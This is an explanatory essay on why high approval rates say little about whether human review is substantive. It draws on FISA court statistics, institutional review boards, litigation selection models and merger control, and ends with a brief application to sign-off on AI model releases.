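# What approval rates reveal about whether human sign-off is substantive

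## Sign-off, approval rates and the two review bodies at the centre of the debate

Many risky actions need someone's permission first. Police ask a judge before tapping a telephone, and doctors ask an ethics committee before trying a new drug on patients. A sign-off is a formal human approval that a proposed action needs before it can go ahead, and the approval rate is the share of proposals that are approved. Some reviewers approve nearly everything they receive, and people have long disputed whether this makes their sign-off an empty formality. The usual example is the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which rules in secret on government requests for foreign intelligence surveillance.

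Between 1979 and 2012 federal agencies put 33,900 requests to the FISC, and its judges denied eleven. Clarke's 2014 essay *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* gives the approval rate as 99.97% and collects some reactions to it. Theodore Ruger, a legal scholar, had called the government's success rate unparalleled in any other American court. Laura Donohue, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate committee that it raised a serious question about how far the court was doing the job Congress intended. Clarke himself thinks the rate is poor evidence of neglect, since government lawyers have little reason to bring requests they expect to lose. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, pointed out in letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the figure covers only final applications, so it leaves out those the government abandoned beforehand and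 does not show the changes it made to others. They all accept the figure but disagree about how different it would be if the court were doing its work well rather than badly.

### What an approval rate counts

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a paper on the roles people play in AI systems, compare a required approval, such as a sign-off, to a gate and a power of veto to a switch. A process with a gate waits until the person acts, whereas one with a switch continues unless the person intervenes. A mandatory approval remains a gate on their account, however routine it has become, so an outsider can learn little about a sign-off's quality from the fact that it exists.

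The approval rate depends on what one counts as a proposal. A hypothetical committee receives 100 proposals in a year. It approves 55 as they stand, refuses 5 and sends 40 back for changes. Of those 40 applicants, 33 revise their proposals and win approval, and 7 give up. The first-submission approval rate, the share of proposals approved as first submitted with no change required, is 55%. The final approval rate, the share approved after any changes, resubmissions and withdrawals, is 88% of all proposals received. Counting only the 93 proposals that reached a final decision gives a rate just under 95%. If the chair had privately warned the 5 applicants facing refusal and they had withdrawn too, the same method would give 100%, even though the committee's view of every proposal was unchanged.

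Changes made during review also need to be separated into material and immaterial ones. A change is material if reviewers caused it and it alters the risk or what the approval authorises, not only the wording. If the 40 returned proposals had only their spelling corrected, the low approval rate on first submission would show only that the reviewers were fussy.

Review is substantive if its outcome depends on the merits, so that the reviewer would probably refuse or correct a seriously defective proposal. A rubber stamp is a reviewer who would approve a proposal whether or not it was defective. Both definitions depend on what the reviewer would do with a bad proposal, but a list of past decisions shows only what the reviewer did with the proposals that arrived. If applicants submit only what they expect to be approved (the selection effect), hardly any bad proposals may arrive. A rubber stamp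 need not be lazy or corrupt, since a conscientious reviewer who lacks the knowledge to spot a flaw will approve flawed and sound proposals alike.

### Looking, detecting, refusing

To ask whether a reviewer is a rubber stamp is to ask several things at once:

1. Does the reviewer look at the proposal?
2. Can the reviewer detect a serious defect in it?
3. Would the reviewer, having found a defect, refuse the proposal or insist on a correction?

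Annual statistics don't distinguish the careful approval of a sound proposal from approvals in which review failed. A committee member may approve a study without opening the file. A judge may read every page of an application and still not learn of awkward facts that the investigator left out. A hospital committee may recognise that a study is unsafe and approve it anyway because the researcher brings in a large share of the hospital's grants.

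Baum and Laux list much the same requirements for a person's position in a process to be effective: capacities, information and authority. Capacities and information affect whether the person can detect a defect, and authority affects whether the person can act on it. Baum and Laux also require looking, because they define a human overseer as someone prepared and positioned to monitor consciously as well as to intervene. Someone who has to click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judging, remains a necessary link in the process but provides no oversight.

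Different evidence bears on each question. Deliberation time, the time reviewers spend on a proposal before deciding, bears on whether they look, and short times are more informative than long ones. A reviewer who spends forty seconds on a two-hundred-page file is unlikely to have read it, but one who spends two hours may still miss everything that matters. The catch rate is the share of defective proposals that the reviewer refuses or has corrected. It depends on looking, detecting and refusing together, so a poor catch rate does not by itself show which of them failed. Calculating it also requires knowing which proposals were defective. One way to know is to use planted defects, which are deliberately flawed proposals or files that testers slip into the review stream.

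A reviewer can achieve a good catch rate by refusing everything, so the catch rate has to be reported with the false-alarm rate, the share of sound proposals that the reviewer refuses. Likewise, a low approval rate does not show that review is careful. A committee that drew lots to refuse one proposal in five would approve about 80% of proposals, regardless of their merits.

### How the surveillance court handles a request

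Congress created the FISC in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. *The Evolution and Jurisprudence of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (Donohue, 2021) traces the law to years of hearings that revealed surveillance programmes gathering information on US citizens with little or no oversight, and to a Supreme Court ruling that the government could not conduct surveillance for domestic security without independent judicial control.

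Eleven federal district judges serve on the court part-time. The Chief Justice designates them for terms of up to seven years, and they take turns on duty in Washington, one each week. In an ordinary case, the government asks to intercept a particular target's communications, and the judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power (a category that includes international terrorist groups) or an agent of one, and that the target is using or about to use the telephone or other facility in question.

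The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court publishes its own account of what happens next, which matches Walton's letters on most points. Except in emergencies, Justice Department lawyers submit a proposed application at least seven days before they want a ruling. It is a near-final draft that still lacks the signatures the statute requires, and the lawyers send draft orders with it for the judge to sign. The court's staff do not tell the government who the duty judge is until the Friday evening before the duty week, after the drafts are in, so that the lawyers cannot pick a friendly judge.

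One of the court's staff attorneys, known as legal advisers, then checks the draft against the statute. The adviser often phones the government's lawyers with questions, and afterwards writes the judge an analysis setting out any weaknesses. The adviser may recommend that the judge demand more facts, shorten the period of surveillance or require the government to report on how it uses the authority.

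The judge reads the draft and the analysis and forms a preliminary view. She may be ready to approve without a hearing, may want more information, a hearing, conditions for approval or outside advice, or may intend to deny all or part of the request. A staff attorney passes this view on to the government, which can then add facts, revise the application, ask for a hearing to contest the judge's conditions, submit the application unchanged, postpone it or drop it. Only after this exchange does the government submit a final application for a formal ruling. The judge can still rewrite the government's proposed order or grant a shorter period than requested, and she must give written reasons if she denies the application. An outright denial on the record therefore usually happens only if the government submits a final application after learning that the judge intends to deny it.

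The court keeps the adviser's analysis and the judge's notes, neither of which is public, so that a judge who later considers a renewal can read about any earlier problems with the case.

All of this happens ex parte, meaning that only the applicant takes part and nobody argues the other side. A hearing includes the judge, court staff, the Justice Department lawyer who prepared the application and a witness from the agency that wants the surveillance. Judges also hear requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps ex parte, because warning the target would defeat the purpose. The FISC has the further reason that its material is classified. Clarke notes that the two may differ in later review, however. Evidence from a criminal wiretap usually comes out at trial, where the defendant can ask the judge to exclude it. Surveillance approved by the FISC generally lacks that second check, so the sign-off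 beforehand matters more.

Walton wrote in 2013 that the statute gave the court no mechanism for inviting outside views. The court can now appoint an amicus curiae, an independent legal or technical expert, and must do so when an application raises a novel or significant question of law, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. The court says most applications raise no such question. They depend on the facts about one target, and in those cases the staff attorney is the closest thing to a sceptical opponent.

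Section 702 of the act, under which the government collects the communications of foreigners abroad, has a separate process. The judge reviews the government's certifications and its rules for choosing targets and handling what it collects, and does not rule on each target. Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under a March 2026 court order that runs until March 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

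### How an institutional review board works

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it begins. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, traces the requirement to the National Research Act of 1974. Congress passed that law after the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of African American men and did not offer penicillin to those with syphilis after it had become the standard treatment. The FISC is a single court with a single applicant, whereas there are many IRBs, which review applications from thousands of researchers. Most IRBs are in universities, and others are independent of the organizations that sponsor or conduct the research.

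An IRB has at least five members of varied backgrounds. According to the Office of Research Integrity's *Human Subjects Brief History*, they must include at least one scientist, one nonscientist and one person with no affiliation to the institution. Members may not review a study in which they have a conflicting interest. The researcher submits a protocol, the written plan of the study, and related documents such as the consent form. To approve it, the board must find, among other things, that the study minimizes risks, that participants will learn enough to decide whether to take part, that the researchers will choose them fairly and that their data will stay confidential. No one appears on behalf of the future participants, but the outside member and the nonscientist are there partly to consider the study from the participants' point of view.

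The type of IRB review depends on a study's risk. A study that poses more than minimal risk needs full-board review, in which a majority of the members, including at least one nonscientist, meet to discuss it. The board must review the study again at least once a year while it continues. Minimal risk means roughly the harm or discomfort of daily life or a routine medical examination. Certain minimal-risk studies can receive expedited review by one experienced member, and some research, such as anonymous surveys, needs no IRB review.

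The board may approve a protocol, require changes to it or disapprove it. It may also defer the decision until the researcher has replied, typically because the protocol leaves out something the board needs to know or because the changes it needs are too large to settle at the meeting. Under the federal regulations, a single expedited reviewer can approve a study or ask for changes, but only the full board can disapprove it. An approval rate that pools the two routes therefore includes many cases in which the reviewer could not disapprove the study.

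IRBs and the FISC both send proposals back, but they leave different records of it. An IRB records "modifications required" as a formal outcome. At the FISC, much of the same work happens in phone calls and revised drafts before the final application is submitted. Two bodies that corrected their applicants equally often could therefore publish very different figures.

Commercial incentives may affect whether a reviewer would refuse a study. GAO reports that some policymakers worry that independent boards with a profit motive, which earn more by reviewing more studies, might put volume ahead of protecting participants. This worry does not establish that any board did so. Federal regulators could not have settled the matter because, as GAO found, the two agencies that oversee IRBs check whether boards follow the rules but had never assessed how well the boards' reviews protect participants.

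### Sign-off on an AI release

Before a company releases an AI model to customers or the public, staff test, for example, whether it could help a user do serious harm and whether its safeguards withstand attempts to get around them. Based on the results, the people with authority over the release may approve it, require further safeguards, limit access to certain users, delay it or refuse it. This is a sign-off only if the company withholds the model until they approve it. If the release goes ahead on its planned date unless somebody objects, they have only a veto.

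Sign-off on AI models differs from review by the court and the IRB in two ways. First, the applicant and reviewer usually work for the same company, so there may be no formal application to count. A model that does badly in testing can go back for more training without anyone recording a refusal. Second, AI systems increasingly help produce the test results, by writing questions, running the tests, marking the answers or summarising the outcome for the people who decide.

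Baum and Laux discuss AI systems already in operation, not releases, but one of their examples also applies to release sign-off. In it, a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in an intensive care unit can override the system, but after long use comes to see danger in a patient much as the system does. They argue that effective oversight requires an ability to assess that is at least partly independent of what is being overseen, and that relying on the system in this way erodes that ability. An executive who reads one model's summary of tests that another model marked may read it closely and be entirely willing to refuse, but still have no independent way to notice that the tests missed something.

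## Why a careful reviewer and a careless one can both approve almost everything

Clarke thinks the government chooses which requests to bring to the surveillance court with a good idea of how the court will rule. The court's 99.97% approval rate is therefore less damning than it would be if the requests were a mix of sound and unsound ones. If the judges became stricter, government lawyers would bring fewer weak requests, and the approval rate might hardly move.

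### Why losing requests may never arrive

The argument is that government lawyers have reasons not to file weak applications. Each application takes up the time of lawyers and investigators, and the Justice Department has complained that the process diverts "scarce intelligence experts" into compiling court submissions. Losing is also embarrassing, more so for a lawyer who appears before the same few judges year after year. Lin (2015), in *On the FISA Court and "Rubber Stamping"*, adds that a Justice Department official's performance review probably covers how the court ruled on his applications, so he won't want many refusals on his record.

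Cost alone would not bring the approval rate close to 100%. An applicant who stands to gain ten times what an application costs should file any request with a better than one-in-ten chance of approval, and the government may value a wiretap on a suspected terrorist far more highly than that. So the applicant must also be able to predict which requests will be approved. Clarke points out that the government had made 33,900 requests by 2012 and must have learned something from them about the judges' standards. He admits this premise is harder to defend than the one about cost, since applying a law takes judgment and some cases will always be close.

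The early signal settles close cases before a formal ruling. Before the government submits a final application, a staff attorney tells it how the judge is inclined to rule. Clarke asks what would happen without this step if a good request had an 80% chance of success, a very good one 90% and a stellar one 99%. The government would probably file many merely good requests, since an 80% chance is worth taking, and lose a fair number of them. With the signal, it can improve a good request until it is stellar or drop one that won't pass, so the judge never formally refuses either.

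Some evidence suggests that the signal is real. Walton reported that the court's inquiries or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters over three months in 2013. According to MLex (2026), James Boasberg, another former presiding judge, told a privacy conference this March that the judges frequently push back and require agencies to modify their requests. Both judges were describing their own court, and neither said how many drafts the government gave up on.

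If the premises hold, the government wins nearly every time, however strict the judges are. Clarke concludes that adding an outside advocate in the most significant cases would probably not change the approval rate, and that even a process that satisfied the court's fiercest critics might approve everything. His premises concern one applicant and one court, so anyone who applies the argument to an ethics committee, or to release decisions inside an AI company, has to check whether they hold there.

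### The disputes that reach a court

The idea comes from the economics of litigation. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Priest and Klein (1984) observed that most legal disputes settle and argued that those reaching trial are "neither a random nor a representative sample" of all disputes. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) explains their model and reviews later evidence.

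The model places each dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. The plaintiff would win every case on one side of the standard and lose every case on the other. Neither party knows exactly where their case lies, and each estimates its position with some random error. From that estimate each works out the plaintiff's chance of winning. They go to trial only if

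*P*ₚ − *P*_d > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

where *P*ₚ is the plaintiff's estimate of that chance and *P*_d the defendant's, *C* is what a trial would cost the two of them together, *S* is what settling would cost them, and *J* is the damages at stake. In words, the plaintiff must be more optimistic than the defendant by enough to make up for the extra cost of a trial.

Disagreements that large occur mostly in close cases. Suppose the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the legal standard, and the defendant's estimate is one standard deviation lower. The plaintiff puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%, so a trial is likely. If both estimates were two standard deviations lower still, the chances would be about 2% and 0.1%, and the two sides would settle because they disagree so little. Because most trials are close cases, plaintiffs should win about half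 of them, whatever the legal standard, if both sides have the same amount at stake and make very accurate estimates.

The fifty-percent prediction made the article famous, but Klerman and Lee find only modest empirical support for it. There is much better support for the claim that trials are an unrepresentative sample. In one study, experts read the files of medical malpractice claims and judged whether the doctors had made an error. Of the claims where they found an error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the claims where they found none. However, a study of contingent-fee cases in New York City found little or no selection.

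In an ex parte proceeding, the same reasoning leads to a very different win rate. The applicant has no opponent to settle with and gets nothing if it doesn't file, so its confidence alone decides whether the case reaches a judge. A well-informed applicant tends to file near-certain winners and hold back close calls, which pulls the win rate towards 100%, whereas selection between two opponents pulls it towards half.

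Priest and Klein went further and thought selection so strong that a win rate could reveal nothing about the legal standard or the people applying it. Klerman and Lee consider this largely false. Priest and Klein took a trial rate of about 1% to mean that 99% of American cases settled, but judges dispose of many cases on motions before trial, and a better estimate of the settlement rate is about two-thirds. Selection is therefore only partial, and differences in win rates between judges or over time can still be informative. This is a reason to be wary of reading Clarke as having shown that approval rates mean nothing. But surveillance lawyers, unlike most litigants, learn the judge's view before they commit themselves, so selection may be more complete in their case.

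### Other proceedings with only one side present

Clarke tested his explanation on other ex parte proceedings, where approval rates should be similarly high if he was right, and they were. Between 1968 and 2012, state and federal agencies made 50,419 requests for criminal wiretaps under Title III, the 1968 law that governs them. Judges approved 99.93% and refused roughly 35. In the year to September 2008, judges also approved 760 of 763 requests (99.6%) for delayed-notice warrants, which allow police to search a place and inform the owner afterwards.

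Later counts are similar. U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2022* lists 18,229 requests, of which judges denied 55 and modified 17. The *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023* lists 16,987 requests, with 73 denials and 33 modifications. Judges granted 99.6% of requests as asked in 2022 and 99.4% in 2023. The number of requests had grown more than twentyfold since 2008, though part of that growth may reflect fuller reporting, yet the share that judges granted had barely changed.

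Some comparisons even favour the surveillance court (FISC). The Washington Times (2016) reported that judges denied none of the 4,148 wiretaps requested in 2015. In 2016, according to emptywheel's *Confirmed* (2017), a post on a national-security blog, ordinary courts denied 2 of 3,170 wiretap requests, while the FISC denied 8 of 1,485 individual applications in full and partly denied or modified a significant number of others. emptywheel concluded that the FISC was less of a rubber stamp than the ordinary courts. The FISC's rate of outright denial was more than eight times as high, but the comparison rests on only ten denials in total, and the government might have brought the FISC weaker requests.

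The comparisons rule out some explanations specific to the FISC. Judge James Carr, who used to sit on the court, attributed its approval rate to the low standard of proof the government must meet. Clarke replies that applicants for ordinary wiretaps and delayed-notice warrants must meet a higher standard but succeed about as often. Others blame the large share of Republican appointees on the FISC, but Clarke answers that the federal judges who handle the other requests are more politically mixed and approve them about as often.

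### What the comparison leaves open

Perhaps the ordinary judges are rubber stamps as well. *A Rubber Stamp, Not A Court* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2013) quotes Nancy Gertner, a former federal judge, who said that courts had substantially diluted the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches, even in ordinary police cases, and that one could only imagine what happened when national security was at stake. If she is right, the 99.93% approval rate for wiretaps is no benchmark for diligent review. Clarke finds this kind of objection credible, but replies that critics would then have a complaint against ex parte proceedings in general and should stop singling out one court. That is a fair reply to critics who do single it out, but it gives no reason to think that any of these judges reviews requests carefully.

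Two almost identical approval rates can also have quite different causes because applicants face different deterrents. The prospect of a challenge at trial would discourage many weak requests for criminal wiretaps even if the approving judge signed everything. The average wiretap in U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* cost $92,963 to install and monitor, which gives agencies another reason to save them for promising cases. Applicants to the FISC seldom face a challenge at trial, so discouraging weak requests depends more on the judge.

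A deeper problem with Clarke's argument is that the government would also win every time before a judge who never refused anything. Applications would still take effort, and the government would still know how the judge would rule, but it would have less reason to hold back. It would submit requests that a strict judge would have deterred, so the requests would get worse while the approval rate stayed at 100%. Clarke partly concedes this when he writes that people should care about the substance of what the court approves, not how often it approves. His argument shows that we can't infer from a high approval rate that the court is careless, but it doesn't let us infer that the court is careful either.

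Pre-screening by applicants protects the public only if applicants expect the reviewer to refuse a bad proposal. Carpenter and Ting (2007) formally model this in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, using a company that seeks approval for a product. The company knows more about the product than the regulator, which wants a higher standard of quality than the company would choose. The company can run experiments whose results the regulator also sees, and after each one it may submit the product, continue testing or give up. Testing and submitting both cost money.

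In the model, the regulator can keep the worst products from ever reaching her, but she can't screen out those just below her standard, because they look too much like those just above it. Where she can't tell the two apart, she refuses some submissions, often enough that a company with a poor product gains nothing by submitting it. If she became optimistic and accepted every product with the same test record, companies would submit good and bad products alike. High submission costs discourage bad applications, but they also lead the regulator to treat a company's willingness to pay as a sign of quality, so she approves more readily and wrongly approves more products.

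Real applicants do a lot of screening. Carpenter and Ting had reliable records on 16,723 drugs that had reached human testing, and companies had submitted only 2,789 of them, about one in six, to the US Food and Drug Administration. The rest were abandoned or in limbo. This shows how much of the sorting can take place before there is anything to approve, though it doesn't measure fear of the regulator, since companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons.

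Merger control gives more direct evidence about the threat of refusal. Competition authorities can block a merger or approve it after negotiating changes, such as the sale of part of the business. In *Settle for Now but Block for Tomorrow*, Seldeslachts, Clougherty and Barros (2009) found that companies notified fewer mergers in the periods after an authority had blocked some. Negotiated settlements had no such effect, and if anything were followed by slightly more notifications. An earlier version of the research, described in a VoxEU column, covered 28 jurisdictions between 1992 and 2005.

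A negotiated settlement is the nearest counterpart to an application that the government amends at a judge's request. If surveillance lawyers behave like merging companies, amending an application improves it but doesn't discourage the next weak one. They may well behave differently, because a blocked merger is a public and costly defeat. Authorities also don't block mergers at random, so other things may have changed at the same time as a block.

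Even rare refusals can have an effect. The VoxEU column also gives an estimate from the Netherlands, where the competition authority took only about three enforcement actions a year and each appears to have affected 7.5 potential mergers. A reviewer known to be firm might go years without refusing anyone. But if no one can recall a refusal, applicants' belief that the reviewer would refuse them must come from what happens to drafts.

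The number of surveillance requests is a poor measure of deterrence because it changes for too many other reasons. Wiretaps by the Drug Enforcement Administration fell from 1,157 in 2024 to 416 in 2025, which the agency attributed to having cleared a historic backlog the year before. For mergers, Barros, Clougherty and Seldeslachts argue in *How to Measure the Deterrence Effects of Merger Policy* that the number of proposals is a better indicator of a change in policy than their mix.

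### Two reviewers and a thousand proposals

A made-up example shows how little the approval rate may differ between good and bad review. Two reviewers, A and B, receive the same 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are defective. A catches 90% of the defective proposals and B catches 10%. Each wrongly refuses 0.5% of the sound proposals, or about 5 of 990. Neither asks for changes, so every catch is a refusal.

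| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Defective proposals refused | 9 | 1 |
| Sound proposals refused | about 5 | about 5 |
| All refusals | about 14 | about 6 |
| Approval rate | 98.6% | 99.4% |
| Defective proposals approved | 1 | 9 |

Reviewer B approves nine times as many defective proposals as Reviewer A, but their approval rates differ by less than one percentage point. They treat sound proposals alike, so they can differ only over the 10 defective ones, which make up 1% of the total. Even a perfect reviewer and one who caught nothing would have approval rates only one point apart.

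A shorter record barely distinguishes A from B. If each proposal is equally likely to be defective and none affects another, the chance that a reviewer approves 20 in a row is the approval rate raised to the 20th power. This is 0.98605²⁰, or about 76%, for A and 0.99405²⁰, or about 89%, for B. Someone who initially thought the reviewer was equally likely to be A or B should raise the probability of B only from 50% to 54% after seeing 20 approvals out of 20.

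A record of 20 approvals and no refusals also doesn't establish that the reviewer rarely refuses. A reviewer who refuses 14% of proposals in the long run has about a 5% chance of refusing none of the next 20, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. Zero refusals in 20 is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a true refusal rate from zero to about 14%. The top of that range is ten times A's rate.

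An unbroken record of approvals is informative only when it is long. Reviewer A would have less than a 5% chance of approving 214 proposals in a row, while Reviewer B would still have a 28% chance. A committee that sees hundreds of proposals a year would reach 214 quickly. An AI company that signs off a few major releases a year might need decades, and by then both the reviewers and the proposals would have changed.

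The surveillance court has decided enough cases that chance is not a problem, but its approval rate still doesn't show how carefully the judges reviewed them. The court denied eleven of 33,900 requests. If the judges refused nine out of ten defective final applications, the government would have submitted only about twelve defective ones. If they refused one in a hundred, it would have submitted around 1,100. The approval rate is 99.97% in both cases, so anyone who uses it to defend the court needs other grounds for believing that almost all the final applications were sound.

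The difficulty is easy to write down. Let *d* be the share of proposals that are defective, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Then

approval rate = 1 − *dc* − (1 − *d*)*f*

Reviewer A's approval rate is 1 − (0.01 × 0.9) − (0.99 × 0.005), or 98.6%, as shown in the table. An outsider who knows only the approval rate has one equation with three unknowns.

Changing the quality of the proposals can erase or reverse the difference between A's and B's approval rates. Suppose applicants learn that A is strict and hold back nine of the ten defective proposals, as Clarke would expect. A now receives 991 proposals, one of them defective, and approves 99.4%, exactly B's rate in the table. Or suppose applicants learn that B is lax, and 94 of the next 1,000 proposals are defective. B refuses about 9 of those and between 4 and 5 of the sound ones. B's approval rate drops to 98.6%, the same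 as A's in the table, although B is no stricter than before and about 85 defective proposals go through.

A careless reviewer can also reach the same approval rate by being fussier. If B still missed nine defects in ten but wrongly refused 1.3% of sound proposals instead of 0.5%, the approval rate would again be 98.6%.

An outsider needs more than the approval rate to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one. Rechecking refused proposals can show how many were sound, and auditing approved ones later can reveal defects the reviewer missed. Planting defects in proposals is the most direct way to measure what share of defects the reviewer catches.

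## What the surveillance court's counts show

The Justice Department has reported its surveillance requests every year since 1979. By the end of 2002, the FISC's judges had approved over 15,000 applications without denying one, according to *Trump's First Year Sees a Record Number of FISA "Denials"* (2018), a commentary from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank. The department did not report a modified order until 2001. A letter from Attorney General Janet Reno (1999) lists 796 applications and 796 orders for 1998, with none modified or denied.

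All eleven denials among the 33,900 requests made by 2012 date from 2003 or later, and even in those ten years the judges denied fewer than one request in a thousand. The 33,900 includes renewals, because the U.S. Code's *Report of electronic surveillance* (2018) requires the Justice Department to count applications for extensions as well as for new orders. An agency that watches one suspect for a year under 90-day orders adds four requests to the total. Renewals are probably easier to win, since a judge has already found probable cause against the same target.

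Few people outside Washington paid attention to these numbers until June 2013, when newspapers published secret documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). One was a FISC order that made the telephone company Verizon hand over its customers' call records in bulk. Ruger and Donohue's criticisms of the approval rate date from that summer. Walter Mondale, a former vice president who had sat on the Senate committee whose findings led to the 1978 act, went further in a 2016 *Minnesota Law Review* article with two co-authors. They argued that the court had stopped acting as a neutral magistrate ruling on one target at a time and had begun approving whole surveillance programmes. If they are right, a better approval rate would not answer their criticism, because the Verizon order and an order to tap one suspect's phone each count as one approval.

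Walton replied for the judges that October. His figure of 24.4% came from a tally the court had begun in July, which included changes to the information the government supplied as well as to the authority the court granted. He left out typing corrections and thought the three months were typical. The figure was the first public evidence of how much happened before a final application. But it covered only one quarter, and the court was counting its own interventions while being criticized for not intervening.

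The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The 2017 FISA Reporting Season Has Ended* (2018) quotes a different defence from another judge, Dennis Saylor, who said that no other country puts a court between the government and its citizens in foreign intelligence surveillance. Even if that is true, it is a reason to value having the court, but it doesn't show how well the judges review applications.

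### Two official counts of the same year

Congress responded to the Snowden disclosures with the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which required the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to publish its own count. That count appears each year in the *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The Justice Department still publishes its older count, so the public gets two sets of figures for the same court each year, and they differ widely.

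The Justice Department (2026) reported both counts for 2025 in a letter to Congress. By its own method, the government filed 254 final applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches, 250 of which sought electronic surveillance. The court approved all 250 and modified the proposed orders in eight. By the Administrative Office's method, the court received 257 applications. It granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full.

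The two sets fit together if one follows the applications through the process:

1. The government sends the court its drafts. The Administrative Office's count takes in what happens from this point on.
2. In three cases the application fails. The Administrative Office treats an application as denied if the judge formally refuses it, and also if the government drops it after learning that the court would not grant it as proposed. The three denials account exactly for the gap between 257 and 254, so these were almost certainly drafts that the government never filed in final form.
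3. In 97 cases (the 82 modified and the 15 denied in part) the court's review changes the order. Usually the lawyers make the change themselves and file a final application that already includes it.
4. The government files 254 final applications. The Justice Department starts counting only here, so it picks up a change only if the judge alters the order after this point.

The department's count therefore leaves out between 85 and 89 of the 97 changed orders. The exact number is uncertain because the letter does not report modifications for the four applications that sought only a physical search.

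The final approval rate for 2025 is 100% on the Justice Department's figures and 98.8% on the Administrative Office's, which include the three abandoned drafts. The first-submission approval rate is 61%. All three figures are correct, and a defender or critic of the court could cite whichever supported their view.

The choice of count can reverse a trend. The Administrative Office's figures show that the share of applications the court changed or refused rose from 31% in 2017 to 39% in 2025. The Justice Department counts only changes made after the final filing. It reported that the court modified 154 of 1,349 final applications in 2017, or 11% (Justice Department, 2018). The equivalent figure for 2025 is 3%, which on its own would suggest that the judges had become much more lenient. But the government and the court were settling more of their differences over the draft, so changes after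 the final filing fell from more than a third of all changes in 2017 to fewer than one in eight in 2025.

### What counts as a modification

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts only "substantive" modifications to the proposed order. Its report for 2024 gives four examples. The court may add a reporting requirement or alter one the government proposed, change the description of the person, facility or property the order covers, alter the minimization procedures (which limit what agencies can keep and share about Americans), or shorten the period of surveillance.

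Most of these would be material changes, since they alter what the order authorises or how closely the court can watch its use, but they differ greatly in importance. Cutting a 90-day order to 30 days is a real restriction, whereas changing a target's description could mean anything from removing the wrong person to tidying up an address. The office does not publish how many modifications fall under each heading, so the 82 in 2025 might be mostly shorter orders or mostly extra reports to the court.

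Denials in part have the same weakness. The office uses this category when the court approves some targets, places or methods of collection and refuses others. An application counts the same whether the court refuses one of a dozen phone numbers or the main target.

The office's counts also leave out some of the court's most useful work. The office acknowledges that the court's questions sometimes lead the government to make material changes to an application, such as adding facts to show probable cause, but it still counts the application as granted if the proposed order stays the same. For example, a draft may arrive with too little evidence that the target is a foreign agent, which is about the most serious defect an application can have. If the staff attorney objects, the FBI supplies the missing evidence, and the judge signs the order as drafted, the office counts the application with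 those that needed no correction.

Boasberg, the former presiding judge, said in March 2026 that the court required changes to about 20% of applications, MLex reports. His examples were questions to the government about how the court can know that the target, and not his wife, will use a computer, or that a contact wasn't innocent. The government would naturally answer either question with more evidence, but the Administrative Office wouldn't count that as a change unless the order changed too. Walton's 24.4% did include changes to the government's information, so it is a broader measure than the one in the annual reports and not directly comparable with it.

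Some drafts appear in neither count. The Justice Department describes the Administrative Office's figures as a count of proposed applications, but the office counts only final applications and drafts that the government abandoned after being told the court would not grant them. Its rule does not require counting a draft that the lawyers drop after a discouraging phone call, before the judge has formed a view.

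### Ten years of the courts' count

The table uses the Administrative Office's figures for applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both. It excludes requests for business records and some smaller categories, so its totals are lower than the headline totals in the reports. The 2025 figures come from the Justice Department's letter.

| Year | Applications | Granted as proposed | Modified | Denied in part | Denied in full | Share granted as proposed |
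|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,485 | 1,141 | 310 | 26 | 8 | 77% |
| 2017 | 1,372 | 948 | 353 | 47 | 24 | 69% |
| 2018 | 1,142 | 830 | 245 | 40 | 27 | 73% |
| 2019 | 863 | 586 | 224 | 37 | 16 | 68% |
| 2020 | 489 | 334 | 121 | 22 | 12 | 68% |
| 2021 | 391 | 271 | 97 | 20 | 3 | 69% |
| 2022 | 324 | 221 | 80 | 16 | 7 | 68% |
| 2023 | 329 | 243 | 71 | 13 | 1 | 74% |
| 2024 | 308 | 228 | 64 | 15 | 0 | 74% |
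| 2025 | 257 | 157 | 82 | 15 | 3 | 61% |

The shares for 2023 and 2024 each leave out one application that was still pending at the end of the year.

Over the ten years the court modified about 24% of the applications it decided, so Boasberg's 20% is, if anything, slightly low. It denied another 4% in part and between 1% and 2% in full. The court was therefore examining at least the applications it changed. The table gives no direct evidence of how closely it examined the other 71%. The government had improved some of those after questions, and others may have received little attention.

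The share of applications granted as proposed was lower in 2025 than in any other year. The drop from 74% is bigger than chance would normally produce among 257 applications, assuming they are independent. The judges may have become stricter, the government may have sent worse drafts, or the average application may have covered more people. The Justice Department reports the number of people targeted for electronic surveillance only in bands, and the band was 1,000 to 1,499 in 2017 and 500 to 999 in 2025. Applications for such surveillance fell from 1,321 to 250. That is roughly one target per application in 2017 and between two and four in 2025. An application that names several people gives the judge more to object to, so the share granted unchanged could fall even if the judges treated each target as before.

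For a few applications, the public record shows why the government changed course. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' report for 2017 describes three matters in which the court said it was considering an amicus curiae because a draft application raised a new or significant question of law. In all three, the government dropped the application or rewrote it to avoid the question. The office's later reports list one more such case (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2019), then two (2020), then one (2021). The reports covering 2021 to 2024 list none.

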